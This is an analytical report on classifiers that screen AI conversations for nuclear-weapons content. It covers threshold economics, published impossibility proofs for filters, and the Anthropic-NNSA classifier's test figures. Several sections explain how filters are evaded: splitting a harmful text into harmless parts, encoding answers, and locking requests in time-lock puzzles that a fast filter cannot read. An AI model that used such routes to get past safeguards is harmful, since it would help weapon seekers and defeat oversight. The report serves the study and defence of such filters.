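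That limit applies to each extra catch, and the average can look acceptable even when the extra catches exceed the limit. The example classifier raises about 10.5 false alarms per catch. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 20 of the 50 missed conversations but add 30,000 false alarms. The average would still look acceptable at 41 per catch, but each extra catch would add 1,500 false alarms, which is too many for this developer.

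*L* is the damage from a nuclear attack multiplied by the chance that answering this conversation decides whether the attack happens. A developer who fears catastrophe puts *L* very high, but its value depends on that chance as well as the damage. Suppose the damage is a trillion dollars and a false alarm wastes one dollar of somebody's time. If the chance is one in a billion, *L* is $1,000 and the developer should flag anything above 0.1%. If it's one in a hundred billion, *L* is $10 and the cut-off rises to about 9%. Nobody can measure chances this small, so a developer who considers only the size of the disaster can justify almost any amount of blocking.

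A physics teacher would choose differently, even one who is careful about nuclear weapons. A blocked answer in the middle of a lesson may waste the time of thirty people, so *C* is larger. If *C* is $100 and *L* is $1,000, the cut-off is again about 9%. The teacher's students are also much less likely to be weapon makers than the general public. If 1 in 10 million classroom conversations were concerning, about 1 in 105,000 of the example classifier's flags would be correct. Since the textbook already contains most of the answers, *L* is close to zero for ordinary homework.

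The developer's interests also differ from those of students and teachers. The developer takes the blame, and perhaps faces legal consequences, if a conversation it allowed contributes to an attack, while false alarms mostly harm students and teachers. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will therefore block more than it should, and a teacher who considers only the lesson would block too little.

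Computer security people often side with the developer. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which describes a detector for malicious commands, recommends accepting more false positives and having analysts sift through them to avoid missing real attacks. But the same passage includes a warning that too many false alerts can hide the real ones, so false alarms can reduce security as well as waste time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, add that blocked information may include a warning or remedy someone needs. For instance, someone who finds an unlabeled radioactive source in a scrapyard needs a chatbot to answer.

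Developers can wait for more evidence before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for systems in which few users are hackers. A simple version is to act only on a second flag. If 1 user in 1,000 were a weapon maker and the flags on a user's conversations were independent, the ratio of 95 would apply twice, and a user flagged twice would be a weapon maker about 90% of the time. But the flags aren't independent, because whatever made the classifier flag a reactor engineer once will probably make it flag the same engineer again.

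### The same words from different people

Classifiers also face a problem that more training can't fix. If a student and a weapon maker type the same question, a filter that uses only the text must give both the same score. If 10,000 people send that question and one of them is a weapon maker, the filter must either flag them all, which produces 9,999 false alarms, or pass them all and miss the weapon maker.

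This proof applies only when a student and a weapon maker send identical text. Few students ask for the practical details that a weapon maker eventually needs, so the share of askers who are dangerous varies with the wording of the request, and a classifier can learn that pattern. A weapon maker can respond by asking only what a student would ask, but the answers will then lack those details.

For questions that both groups ask, the developer can withhold certain answers from everyone instead of trying to judge purpose. Harm classifiers do roughly this, so they also deny answers to specialists with a good reason to ask. Or the developer can use information from outside the text, through account monitoring or trusted-access programmes, which work only as well as their vetting.

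Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, also recommend access controls and user monitoring, but they get there by a different argument, about what happens when a person combines answers. They write a harmful text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where the *e*s are harmless parts and *S* is the way of putting them together. A user who requests each part in a separate conversation can assemble *w* without any filter having seen it. The filter may have judged every part correctly.

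But the user has to know *S*. A chatbot that gives out single letters has supplied the parts of every secret document, but nobody learns any secrets from them. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and think the practical risk needs judging case by case. For nuclear weapons, knowing what belongs with what seems to be a large share of the difficulty. Working that out occupied Livermore's young physicists for about three years, and in the *Progressive* case the government argued that the danger lay in concepts nobody had published together. So this kind of assembly should help a novice less than an expert. A novice could also ask the model for *S*, but a filter could catch that request.

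US secrecy rules explicitly address the same problem. Executive Order 13292, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole "reveals an additional association or relationship". That relationship had to meet the usual standards for secrecy and could not already be apparent from the individual items. The order covered ordinary state secrets but not Restricted Data, which has its own statute. LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, which reproduces the rule from federal regulations, defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items.

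Quist grants at the start of *Classification of Compilations of Information* that it might seem obvious that a compilation of unclassified facts should stay unclassified. One objection to classifying such a compilation is that if it reveals a secret, officials should have classified some of the facts in it. An AI developer could similarly block the individual facts, but many of them are textbook physics.

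Officials who apply the compilation rule also have an advantage over a filter because they can read the whole compilation, while a filter usually processes only one conversation. A company can link the conversations on one account, but it can't link them to the user's conversations under another name or with another company, or to what the user read in a library.

### What computers can't decide

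In a second, more mathematical argument, Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic censorship, which checks whether a text contains given patterns, from semantic censorship, which depends on what the text means or does. Keyword filters are syntactic, while topic and harm classifiers attempt semantic censorship. They then apply Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property or none do). If a chatbot can write any program, no filter can correctly sort all of its programs into harmful and harmless.

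The theorem has little direct bearing on nuclear questions, since an explanation of enrichment isn't a program. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length.

Glukhov and colleagues also give a result for answers of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any code the user asks for, the user can decode it, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful text in some code, so a filter that must catch harmful texts in every code would have to block everything or nothing. The result's weak point is its assumption that the filter sees only the answer. The user has to tell the model about the code somehow, and a filter that reads the whole conversation can look for that. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't cover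 such filters.

Amer and colleagues state the general limit more exactly. For a model that can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. This is easy for a list of banned phrases, so a keyword filter can enforce its own rule perfectly, which no semantic filter can guarantee in general. But even when perfectly enforced, the rule "don't print these words" is a poor substitute for "don't help anyone build a bomb".

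For rules that no algorithm can decide, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. That sounds worse than it is, because the infinitely many texts may be ones that the model almost never writes. Amer and colleagues show this with a simple construction:

1. Collect a finite set of texts that together make up, say, 99.9% of what the model actually produces.
2. Pass the permitted texts in that set.
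3. Block everything else.

This filter never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Nobody could build it, because the set would be astronomically large and someone would have to judge every text in it correctly. But it shows that the impossibility result puts no minimum on a filter's average error rate.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

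Another limit arises because developers want a filter that uses much less computing than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can sometimes exploit this gap. Their main theorem, stated informally, is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can draw harmful answers from the model, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

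The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's weights or internal workings when it judges a prompt, although its designers may have tested the model freely beforehand.
- There are a great many possible innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. (Otherwise it could simply block everything.)

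The standard time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and sets as the solution

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

which is the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*. Somebody who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. No one has proved that a faster general method is impossible, which is why this remains an assumption.

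In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and uses the puzzle's random-looking digits to choose which innocent-looking prompt to write. The prompt looks like any other innocent one, and the filter doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle. The model runs longer, so it can recover the request and answer it.

The model in the theorem is invented, however. Ball and colleagues designed it to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They reply that flaws that looked contrived have caused real losses, and cite a 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), has a better answer. An outside body that can't look inside a company's model needs a filter that works for any model, so a single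 counterexample shows that no fast filter of that kind exists.

That seems right for a regulator or an outside auditor. It matters less to a company filtering its own model, which can look inside. Anthropic's probe, for example, reads the activations of the model it guards and so falls outside the third assumption. By the time the model is acting on a hidden request, it has already done the slow computation, and a probe may be able to see the result at almost no cost. (Whether it would recognise the result is another matter.)

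The theorem shows that some model defeats every fast outside filter. It doesn't show that every model does, or how often a given filter fails on the prompts people actually send. People often draw broader conclusions from it. The conference version ends by arguing that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, and Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any filter-based system.

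Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In that proof, too, they choose the definition of harm, counting an answer as harmful if it contains a locked message that only a very long computation would reveal. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a weapon are presumably close to that case, since a person has to be able to read and follow them. The theorem applies better to their example of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

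None of these results shows that an imperfect filter is useless. Glukhov and colleagues, who are about as pessimistic as anyone here, accept that machine-learning filters can make attacks harder. Amer and colleagues give a formula that helps to show what "harder" is worth. If a share *α* of all uses come from attackers, each of whom gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability *σ*, and every such answer does at least *λ* of harm, then

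expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*.

A low average error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't reduce this, because the attacker picks the prompts. But the developer can reduce *σ*, and in most cases the filter is worth having even if *σ* stays above zero.

A failed attempt can also get the attacker banned. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *σ*, leads to a ban with probability *r*, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is *σ* / (*σ* + *r*). With *σ* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that's about 9%, whereas without bans an attacker who kept trying would be certain to succeed eventually. Real attackers have better odds than this, since they can learn from their failures, open new accounts, and copy each other. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend a lot of time and lose many accounts doing it, but once it's public, everyone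 else has a *σ* close to 1 until the developer fixes it.

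## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates conversations about developing nuclear weapons from other nuclear conversations. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Test results for filters aimed only at nuclear content are very rarely published. The published results for this one consist of three percentages and a few anecdotes, but quite a lot can be worked out from them with some arithmetic.

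### Testers who know the answers

Outsiders had tested earlier chatbots on nuclear questions. OpenAI invited experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, partly to see whether it could "provide the necessary information to proliferators" of nuclear and other weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). One of them, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours testing it, but she focused on how AI might make accidental conflict more likely. In another early trial, described in *ChatGPT* by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the chatbot produced a plausible design for a molten-salt reactor and named fuel suppliers for the VVER, a Russian reactor type. It also made up details, and the center warned that only someone who knew the specifics well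 could tell how much to believe.

These models are long obsolete, but checking a chatbot's answers is still a problem, and it's worse for weapons than for reactors. A tester without a security clearance who gets a bomb design out of a chatbot can't tell whether it would work, and people who could judge the design aren't allowed to share their assessment with the tester.

In April 2024, NNSA's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means they tried to make the model fail in order to find its weaknesses. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Axios reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had run in one before. The testers then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to last until February 2025. The secrecy presumably protected the questions as well as the answers, since an outsider could learn from a weapon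 designer's questions which details matter.

### Building a filter without trading secrets

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier together. NNSA knew what would worry a weapons expert but couldn't share much of it because it was classified, and Anthropic had real conversations but couldn't share them because it had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes this information gap as the most challenging part of the project, more so than the technical work.

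NNSA's main contribution was a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access. The list isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether an indicator is a topic, a degree of detail or a pattern of questions. It probably describes kinds of requests and contains few technical facts. An official can mark a request for an exact specification as concerning without revealing the correct specification or whether one in the user's message is correct. This would also avoid breaking the rule against confirming that something in the open literature is secret or accurate.

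Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. To check it, they needed conversations that both sides could look at, so they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, meaning invented prompts that no user had sent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300. The work then went round in a cycle:

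1. Anthropic generated prompts, some concerning and some harmless, each with an expected label.
2. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
3. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
4. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and started again.

Anthropic did not have to show NNSA real users' conversations or see any secret information itself. The agency's check on the results is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because a company working alone can only build a classifier that matches its own guesses about what is dangerous.

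The labels separate weapons development from other nuclear subjects, so this is a harm classifier. NNSA's list puts reactors on the harmless side, and Anthropic described a tool for monitoring conversations, without mentioning blocking. Some press coverage suggested otherwise. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described a tool that could block "concerning" conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Such a filter would block much of the material in any nuclear engineering course.

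### What the three percentages show

Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, labeling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described that 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later published a correction.

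Anthropic didn't give the mix of concerning and harmless prompts in its announcement, but the three figures imply it. Since there were no false positives, every wrong label was a missed concerning prompt. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

*c* × 5.2% = 3.8%,

so *c* is about 73%. (The published figures are rounded, so it could be anywhere from 71% to 75%.) In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would be concerning and only about 80 harmless. If FedScoop's "more than 300" refers to the same set, the smallest whole number of misses that fits is 12, out of about 230 concerning prompts.

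The 96.2% accuracy is the least useful of the three figures, because accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of concerning prompts. A program that flagged every prompt in this test would be 73% accurate. If 1 in 1,000 real nuclear conversations were concerning, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

The detection rate is more informative, and the test included enough concerning prompts to measure it fairly well. The classifier missed 12 of 230, which is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 3% to 9% if the prompts were a fair sample of what weapon makers ask.

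The absence of false positives is much harder to interpret. If the classifier's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it passes 80 harmless prompts without an error is (1 − *f*)^80. This chance stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 3.7%, so by the usual statistical convention the test can't rule out any rate below that. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters, assuming that 1 nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning and that the classifier catches 94.8% of those.

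| True false-positive rate | Chance of no errors on 80 harmless prompts | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 49% |
| 1% | 45% | 8.7% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 2.5% |

This result could plausibly have come from a classifier whose flags are nearly always right or from one whose flags are wrong more than nine times in ten. If the false-positive rate were at its upper limit of 3.7%, a million nuclear conversations would produce about 950 correct flags and 37,000 false ones. The true rate may well be far lower, but the data are not enough to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

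A larger test could put a tighter limit on the false-positive rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the classifier would need to pass about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error, and to rule out a rate above 0.01%, about 30,000. Prompts are easy to invent. NNSA's experts have limited time to check labels, but people without a clearance can tell that an exercise from a reactor physics textbook is harmless, so Anthropic could have assembled thousands of these by itself.

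The 1 in 1,000 figure applies only to conversations about nuclear subjects, which most Claude users never raise. Concerning conversations would be much rarer across all traffic, but the classifier should also make far fewer mistakes on recipes than on questions about plutonium.

All of this assumes that the classifier met the test prompts for the first time. Anthropic described a cycle of testing and refinement but mentioned no separate set of prompts kept back for a final test, and Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final figures came from prompts that had already guided the refinement, they are probably too good. For instance, a developer who keeps adjusting a threshold until the last harmless prompt passes will always end with zero false positives on those prompts, whatever happens on new ones. The limit of 3.7%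 would then mean nothing. (The misses are mildly reassuring here. A classifier that had simply memorised its test would have caught all the concerning prompts too. But a developer anxious to avoid false alarms might accept some misses in exchange.)

The prompts may also have resembled each other, because Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples. Four rewordings of one question test a classifier less thoroughly than four different questions. If the 80 harmless prompts were 20 questions in four versions each, the evidence would be closer to 20 successes than 80, and the upper limit would rise to about 14%.

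A better final test would use prompts written by people who hadn't seen the earlier ones, and Anthropic would run it only once. Physicists at the national laboratories could write the concerning half, and physics teachers could write the harmless half.

### The classifier on real traffic

When the classifier was announced, Anthropic was already running it on an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other monitoring. That percentage matters as much as the detection rate, because the classifier can't flag a conversation it doesn't read. If it read a random 10% of conversations, it would catch about 9.5% of the concerning ones. Someone who needed twenty such conversations would still have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if the chances were independent. But if Anthropic selected 10% of accounts instead, the classifier would never read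 any conversations from nine in ten weapon makers, however many they had.

Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its test data. When events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. These were false positives, but Anthropic published no rate for them.

News of this kind would lower the share of flags that are correct even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. In the second row of the table, the false-positive rate is 0.1% and about half the flags are correct. If a crisis multiplies the harmless nuclear conversations by ten while the number of weapon makers stays the same, only about 9% of the flags will be correct. The false-positive rate will probably rise as well, because people who normally ask about power stations will start asking about warheads.

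Anthropic sorted out these false flags with a tool it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A single conversation about a country's uranium may look ambiguous, but when hundreds of similar ones arrive in the same week and all mention the same news story, it is fairly obvious that the news prompted them. Having a second classifier reread each conversation by itself would be less useful because it would lack this context.

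Summarizing conversations as a group might overlook a weapon maker who asks questions during a crisis, because the tool looks for what the conversations have in common and many other people are asking about the crisis too. Anthropic reported no test of whether this happens. The method also needs time for similar conversations to build up, so it suits monitoring better than blocking. If the classifier flags a user on Monday and the summary clears them on Wednesday, the user never notices, whereas a filter that blocked immediately would already have refused to discuss the news.

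The announcement also includes an example of a correct flag. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers were doing routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, because the testers couldn't tailor their prompts to the classifier. But Anthropic didn't say how many of their prompts the classifier missed, and deliberately concerning prompts are probably easier to spot than those of somebody trying to pass for a student. The company gave no example involving a real would-be weapon maker, though there may not have been any.

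### Whether Claude has secrets to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, regards Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, which points readers to WIRED's article on the classifier. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

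The same reasoning casts doubt on the red-teaming. If NNSA's experts tried for a year to get secrets out of Claude and failed, this might show that Claude is safe, or only that it lacks that information. A later model trained on more material could behave differently.

Khlaaf's premise is probably true, since nobody has suggested that Anthropic trained Claude on classified weapon designs. But her conclusion doesn't follow, because people have produced nuclear secrets without having access to any. Phillips did so as a Princeton undergraduate, though Zhang and Henderson quote him calling himself a "below-average" physics student. Livermore's physicists got much further. If a model can do some of this work for its user, its training data needn't contain any secrets. A monitoring tool may also be worth having even if the model's answers are useless, since a person who persistently asks a chatbot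 for help with a bomb is of some interest.

Her objection is stronger against the idea that the classifier has made anyone safer. To do that, it would have to flag conversations in which Claude would otherwise have given real uplift. The published test only measured whether the classifier's labels matched the expected ones. After a year of testing, NNSA presumably has a view on how much Claude could help, but the public cannot check it.

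Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, took a more moderate position. He considered the precaution prudent but objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the risk model behind it, meaning an account of who might misuse the system, at which step, and what the system would add. A government that already enriches uranium and wants to speed up its calculations is a very different user from a small group that has stolen some material and doesn't know what to do with it. A classifier that catches 95% of prompts imitating the small group may catch few of the government's prompts. Without the risk model, outsiders can't tell which users the test prompts imitated.

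Part of any nuclear risk model has to stay secret, but surely not all of it. OpenAI has published some of its reasoning about how people might misuse its models for biological weapons without telling anyone how to make one. Anthropic could say in similarly general terms whether it worries mainly about states or about small groups.

In its published case for the classifier, Anthropic says someone has to keep watch "as AI models become more capable". This answers Khlaaf reasonably well, because it makes the tool a precaution against later models, whatever knowledge the 2025 models contained. It doesn't answer Stephenson, because a company can build a precaution early and still explain what it guards against.

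### After the order of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Stephenson's institution brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. They mostly discussed the use of AI within nuclear forces. The resulting paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists as a policy option regular channels for sharing information among the government, AI developers and the national laboratories. Anthropic and NNSA already had such a channel, but President Trump put it in doubt on 27 February.

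On 27 February, President Trump directed federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The dispute was with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on assurances that the military wouldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the standoff came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

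This affected the Department of Energy, which NNSA belongs to, because the department's laboratories used Claude. Claude was available throughout Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The department and Anthropic had also announced a broader research partnership that could affect the work of all 17 national laboratories (Anthropic, *Genesis Mission partnership*).

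It was unclear how quickly the department had to act. Trump allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" (the administration's name for the Pentagon) that were using Anthropic's products "at various levels". PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* took only the Pentagon to have six months and most other agencies to have to stop at once. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* took the six months to cover any agency already using the technology. Staff at federally funded laboratories were also unsure how far the ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic extended. Research & Development World's *Can your lab still use Claude* described teams freezing new uses of Claude or separating their accounts by contract while they worked it out.

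An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That seems to be the last official statement on the partnership. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. NNSA isn't part of the Pentagon, so the California ruling probably matters more to it, but that ruling doesn't oblige the agency to keep working with Anthropic.

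The order also does not prove that the work stopped. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reported that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate from NNSA, was likely to keep receiving Anthropic's models under an arrangement that the White House chief of staff had personally approved. NNSA may have its own undisclosed exception, or its review may have ended the partnership months ago.

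The classifier can run without NNSA, since it reads conversations on Anthropic's service and doesn't depend on any agency using Claude. The list of indicators should also go out of date slowly, because the physics doesn't change. Without the agency, though, Anthropic would lose expert testing of each new model and would have no one with the clearance to confirm that a new set of labels is right. That loss would grow as newer models became better at the subject. The episode may also have made other companies less willing to speak frankly with the government. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the government's treatment of Anthropic "chills private companies' ability to engage frankly with the government", particularly on national security, where the public sees little.

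Anthropic hoped others would copy the project. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. There's little public sign that they have. OpenAI, which tested whether GPT-4 could help with nuclear weapons in 2023, describes a monitor for its 2026 flagship model that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The industry's other recent precautions have a similar focus. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a safety report which found that several leading developers had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, not because of concerns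 about nuclear weapons.

Developers may think the nuclear risk is smaller, since a chatbot can't supply plutonium. They may also be unable to judge it, because a company can hire biologists to test a model's advice on viruses but can't legally hire anyone to reveal whether its warhead advice is correct. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny. They argue that companies usually see a new capability first, but that weapons experts are needed to judge whether it's dangerous. Most of the Americans qualified to make that judgment about nuclear weapons are employed by NNSA or its laboratories.

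## Controlled comparisons of keyword lists, classifiers and refusal training

Anthropic and NNSA published results for one classifier on one set of prompts, which can't show whether a keyword list would have done as well. Researchers have to run both on the same text to compare them. Most such comparisons use text from biology or chemistry, where labeled examples are public. Some of the most informative experiments sort a model's training documents rather than its conversations.

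### Sorting training documents

A language model learns from hundreds of millions of documents. If a developer removes the documents on a dangerous subject before training, the model may never learn that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology related to biological weapons. They applied a keyword list and then a classifier, so their counts show how often the two disagree.

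A large language model built the initial keyword list by picking out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. Removing terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers left 6,178, including "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", which also turn up in health news and university prospectuses. Any document with at least two of the terms went on to the classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents.

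The main training set had 410 million documents. A smaller set of 89 million, with more scientific papers in it, came at the end of training.

| Training set and classifier threshold | Flagged by the list | Still flagged after the classifier | Share of flags cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, 0.5 | 8.42% | 0.94% | 89% |
| Final set, 0.5 | 9.36% | 2.02% | 78% |
| Final set, 0.0105 | 9.36% | 4.96% | 47% |

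In the main set, the list flagged about 34.5 million documents, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier cleared nearly 31 million of them. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a much lower threshold, 0.0105, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing unwanted ones. At that threshold, the classifier still cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

The classifier makes mistakes too, so not every cleared document is necessarily harmless. Some support comes from a sample of about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged. A larger model judged only 8,538 of them, or 11%, to be on the unwanted topics, which matches the 11% that the classifier kept in the main set. (This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the classifier had learned partly from that model's judgments.)

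On a labeled test set, the same list looked much better, with a detection rate of 98% and a precision of 58%. But about 43% of the test documents were on the unwanted topics, compared with perhaps 1% of the web. The published figures imply that the list flagged about 53% of the harmless test documents, most of which were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. On the web, it flagged only 7% or 8% of harmless documents. A list built the same way from nuclear papers would therefore probably flag much of a reactor physics library and hardly anything else.

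O'Brien and colleagues then trained models on the data filtered at the lower threshold and tested the models' knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions.

| Filter | Score on the unwanted biology | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The classifier kept millions of documents that the keyword list would have removed, and the model's score on the unwanted biology rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With only one model per filter, a difference this small could be chance. Still, there is no sign that the list's unnecessary removals made the model much safer. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

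Anthropic tried something similar with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways to recognise harmful documents. The cheapest was a list of dangerous names, which scored a document by how densely they occurred in it. The most expensive was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and ask it about each document. They scored most of the methods by F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1:

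F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller classifier trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. But Claude had written the test documents, and Sonnet's advantage didn't carry over to real training data. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check after the small classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Any filter tested mainly on synthetic text, including the nuclear classifier, may have the same problem.

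Adding the list of names to the small classifier brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names. The small classifier alone did best. It cut accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the model's margin over guessing, with no significant drop on the other tests. These results don't fairly compare a list with a classifier, because Chen and colleagues designed the list to catch only some kinds of harm and gave it no F1 score.

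Both experiments keep or remove whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning roughly that a filtered model would need 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered one in the subject. The filtering worked better on larger models. In principle, a developer could use this approach to remove one sensitive passage from a physics textbook and keep the rest.

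Figures from sorting documents shouldn't be applied to judging conversations, where users can reword a blocked request and are waiting for an answer. If a filter wrongly discards one chemistry paper out of thousands, the model can learn the same chemistry from the others, but a student whose question is wrongly blocked gets nothing. A list that flags half of general biology can therefore be a sensible first stage for filtering training data and a terrible filter for a biology class. In conversations too, though, a list will probably flag far too much of the field it covers, and a trained model can probably clear most of it.

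### Single words and sustained content

A trained classifier can end up working like a keyword list. If nearly all its harmful training examples mention certain pathogens, it may learn to flag their names. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in probes, which read a model's activations.

The training of Anthropic's probe gives most weight to the 16-token windows with the highest average logits, so one alarming phrase can dominate the result. He and colleagues instead trained a probe on the mean of the eight highest windows:

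*z*(exchange) = (*z̄*₁ + *z̄*₂ + … + *z̄*₈) / 8.

Suppose the highest window in a harmless exchange has a logit of 6 and the next seven have −2. The highest window alone would give a score of 0.998, but the mean is −1, which gives 0.27. If all eight windows have a logit of 3, as they might in a long harmful answer, the score is still 0.95. During training, He and colleagues also penalised uneven scores within harmless exchanges, but not within harmful ones, because a harmful exchange may contain a request in one place and the useful details in another.

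In practice, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single word with an extreme score can still raise the scores of all eight. The method reduces the influence of isolated words but doesn't require evidence from separate parts of the text.

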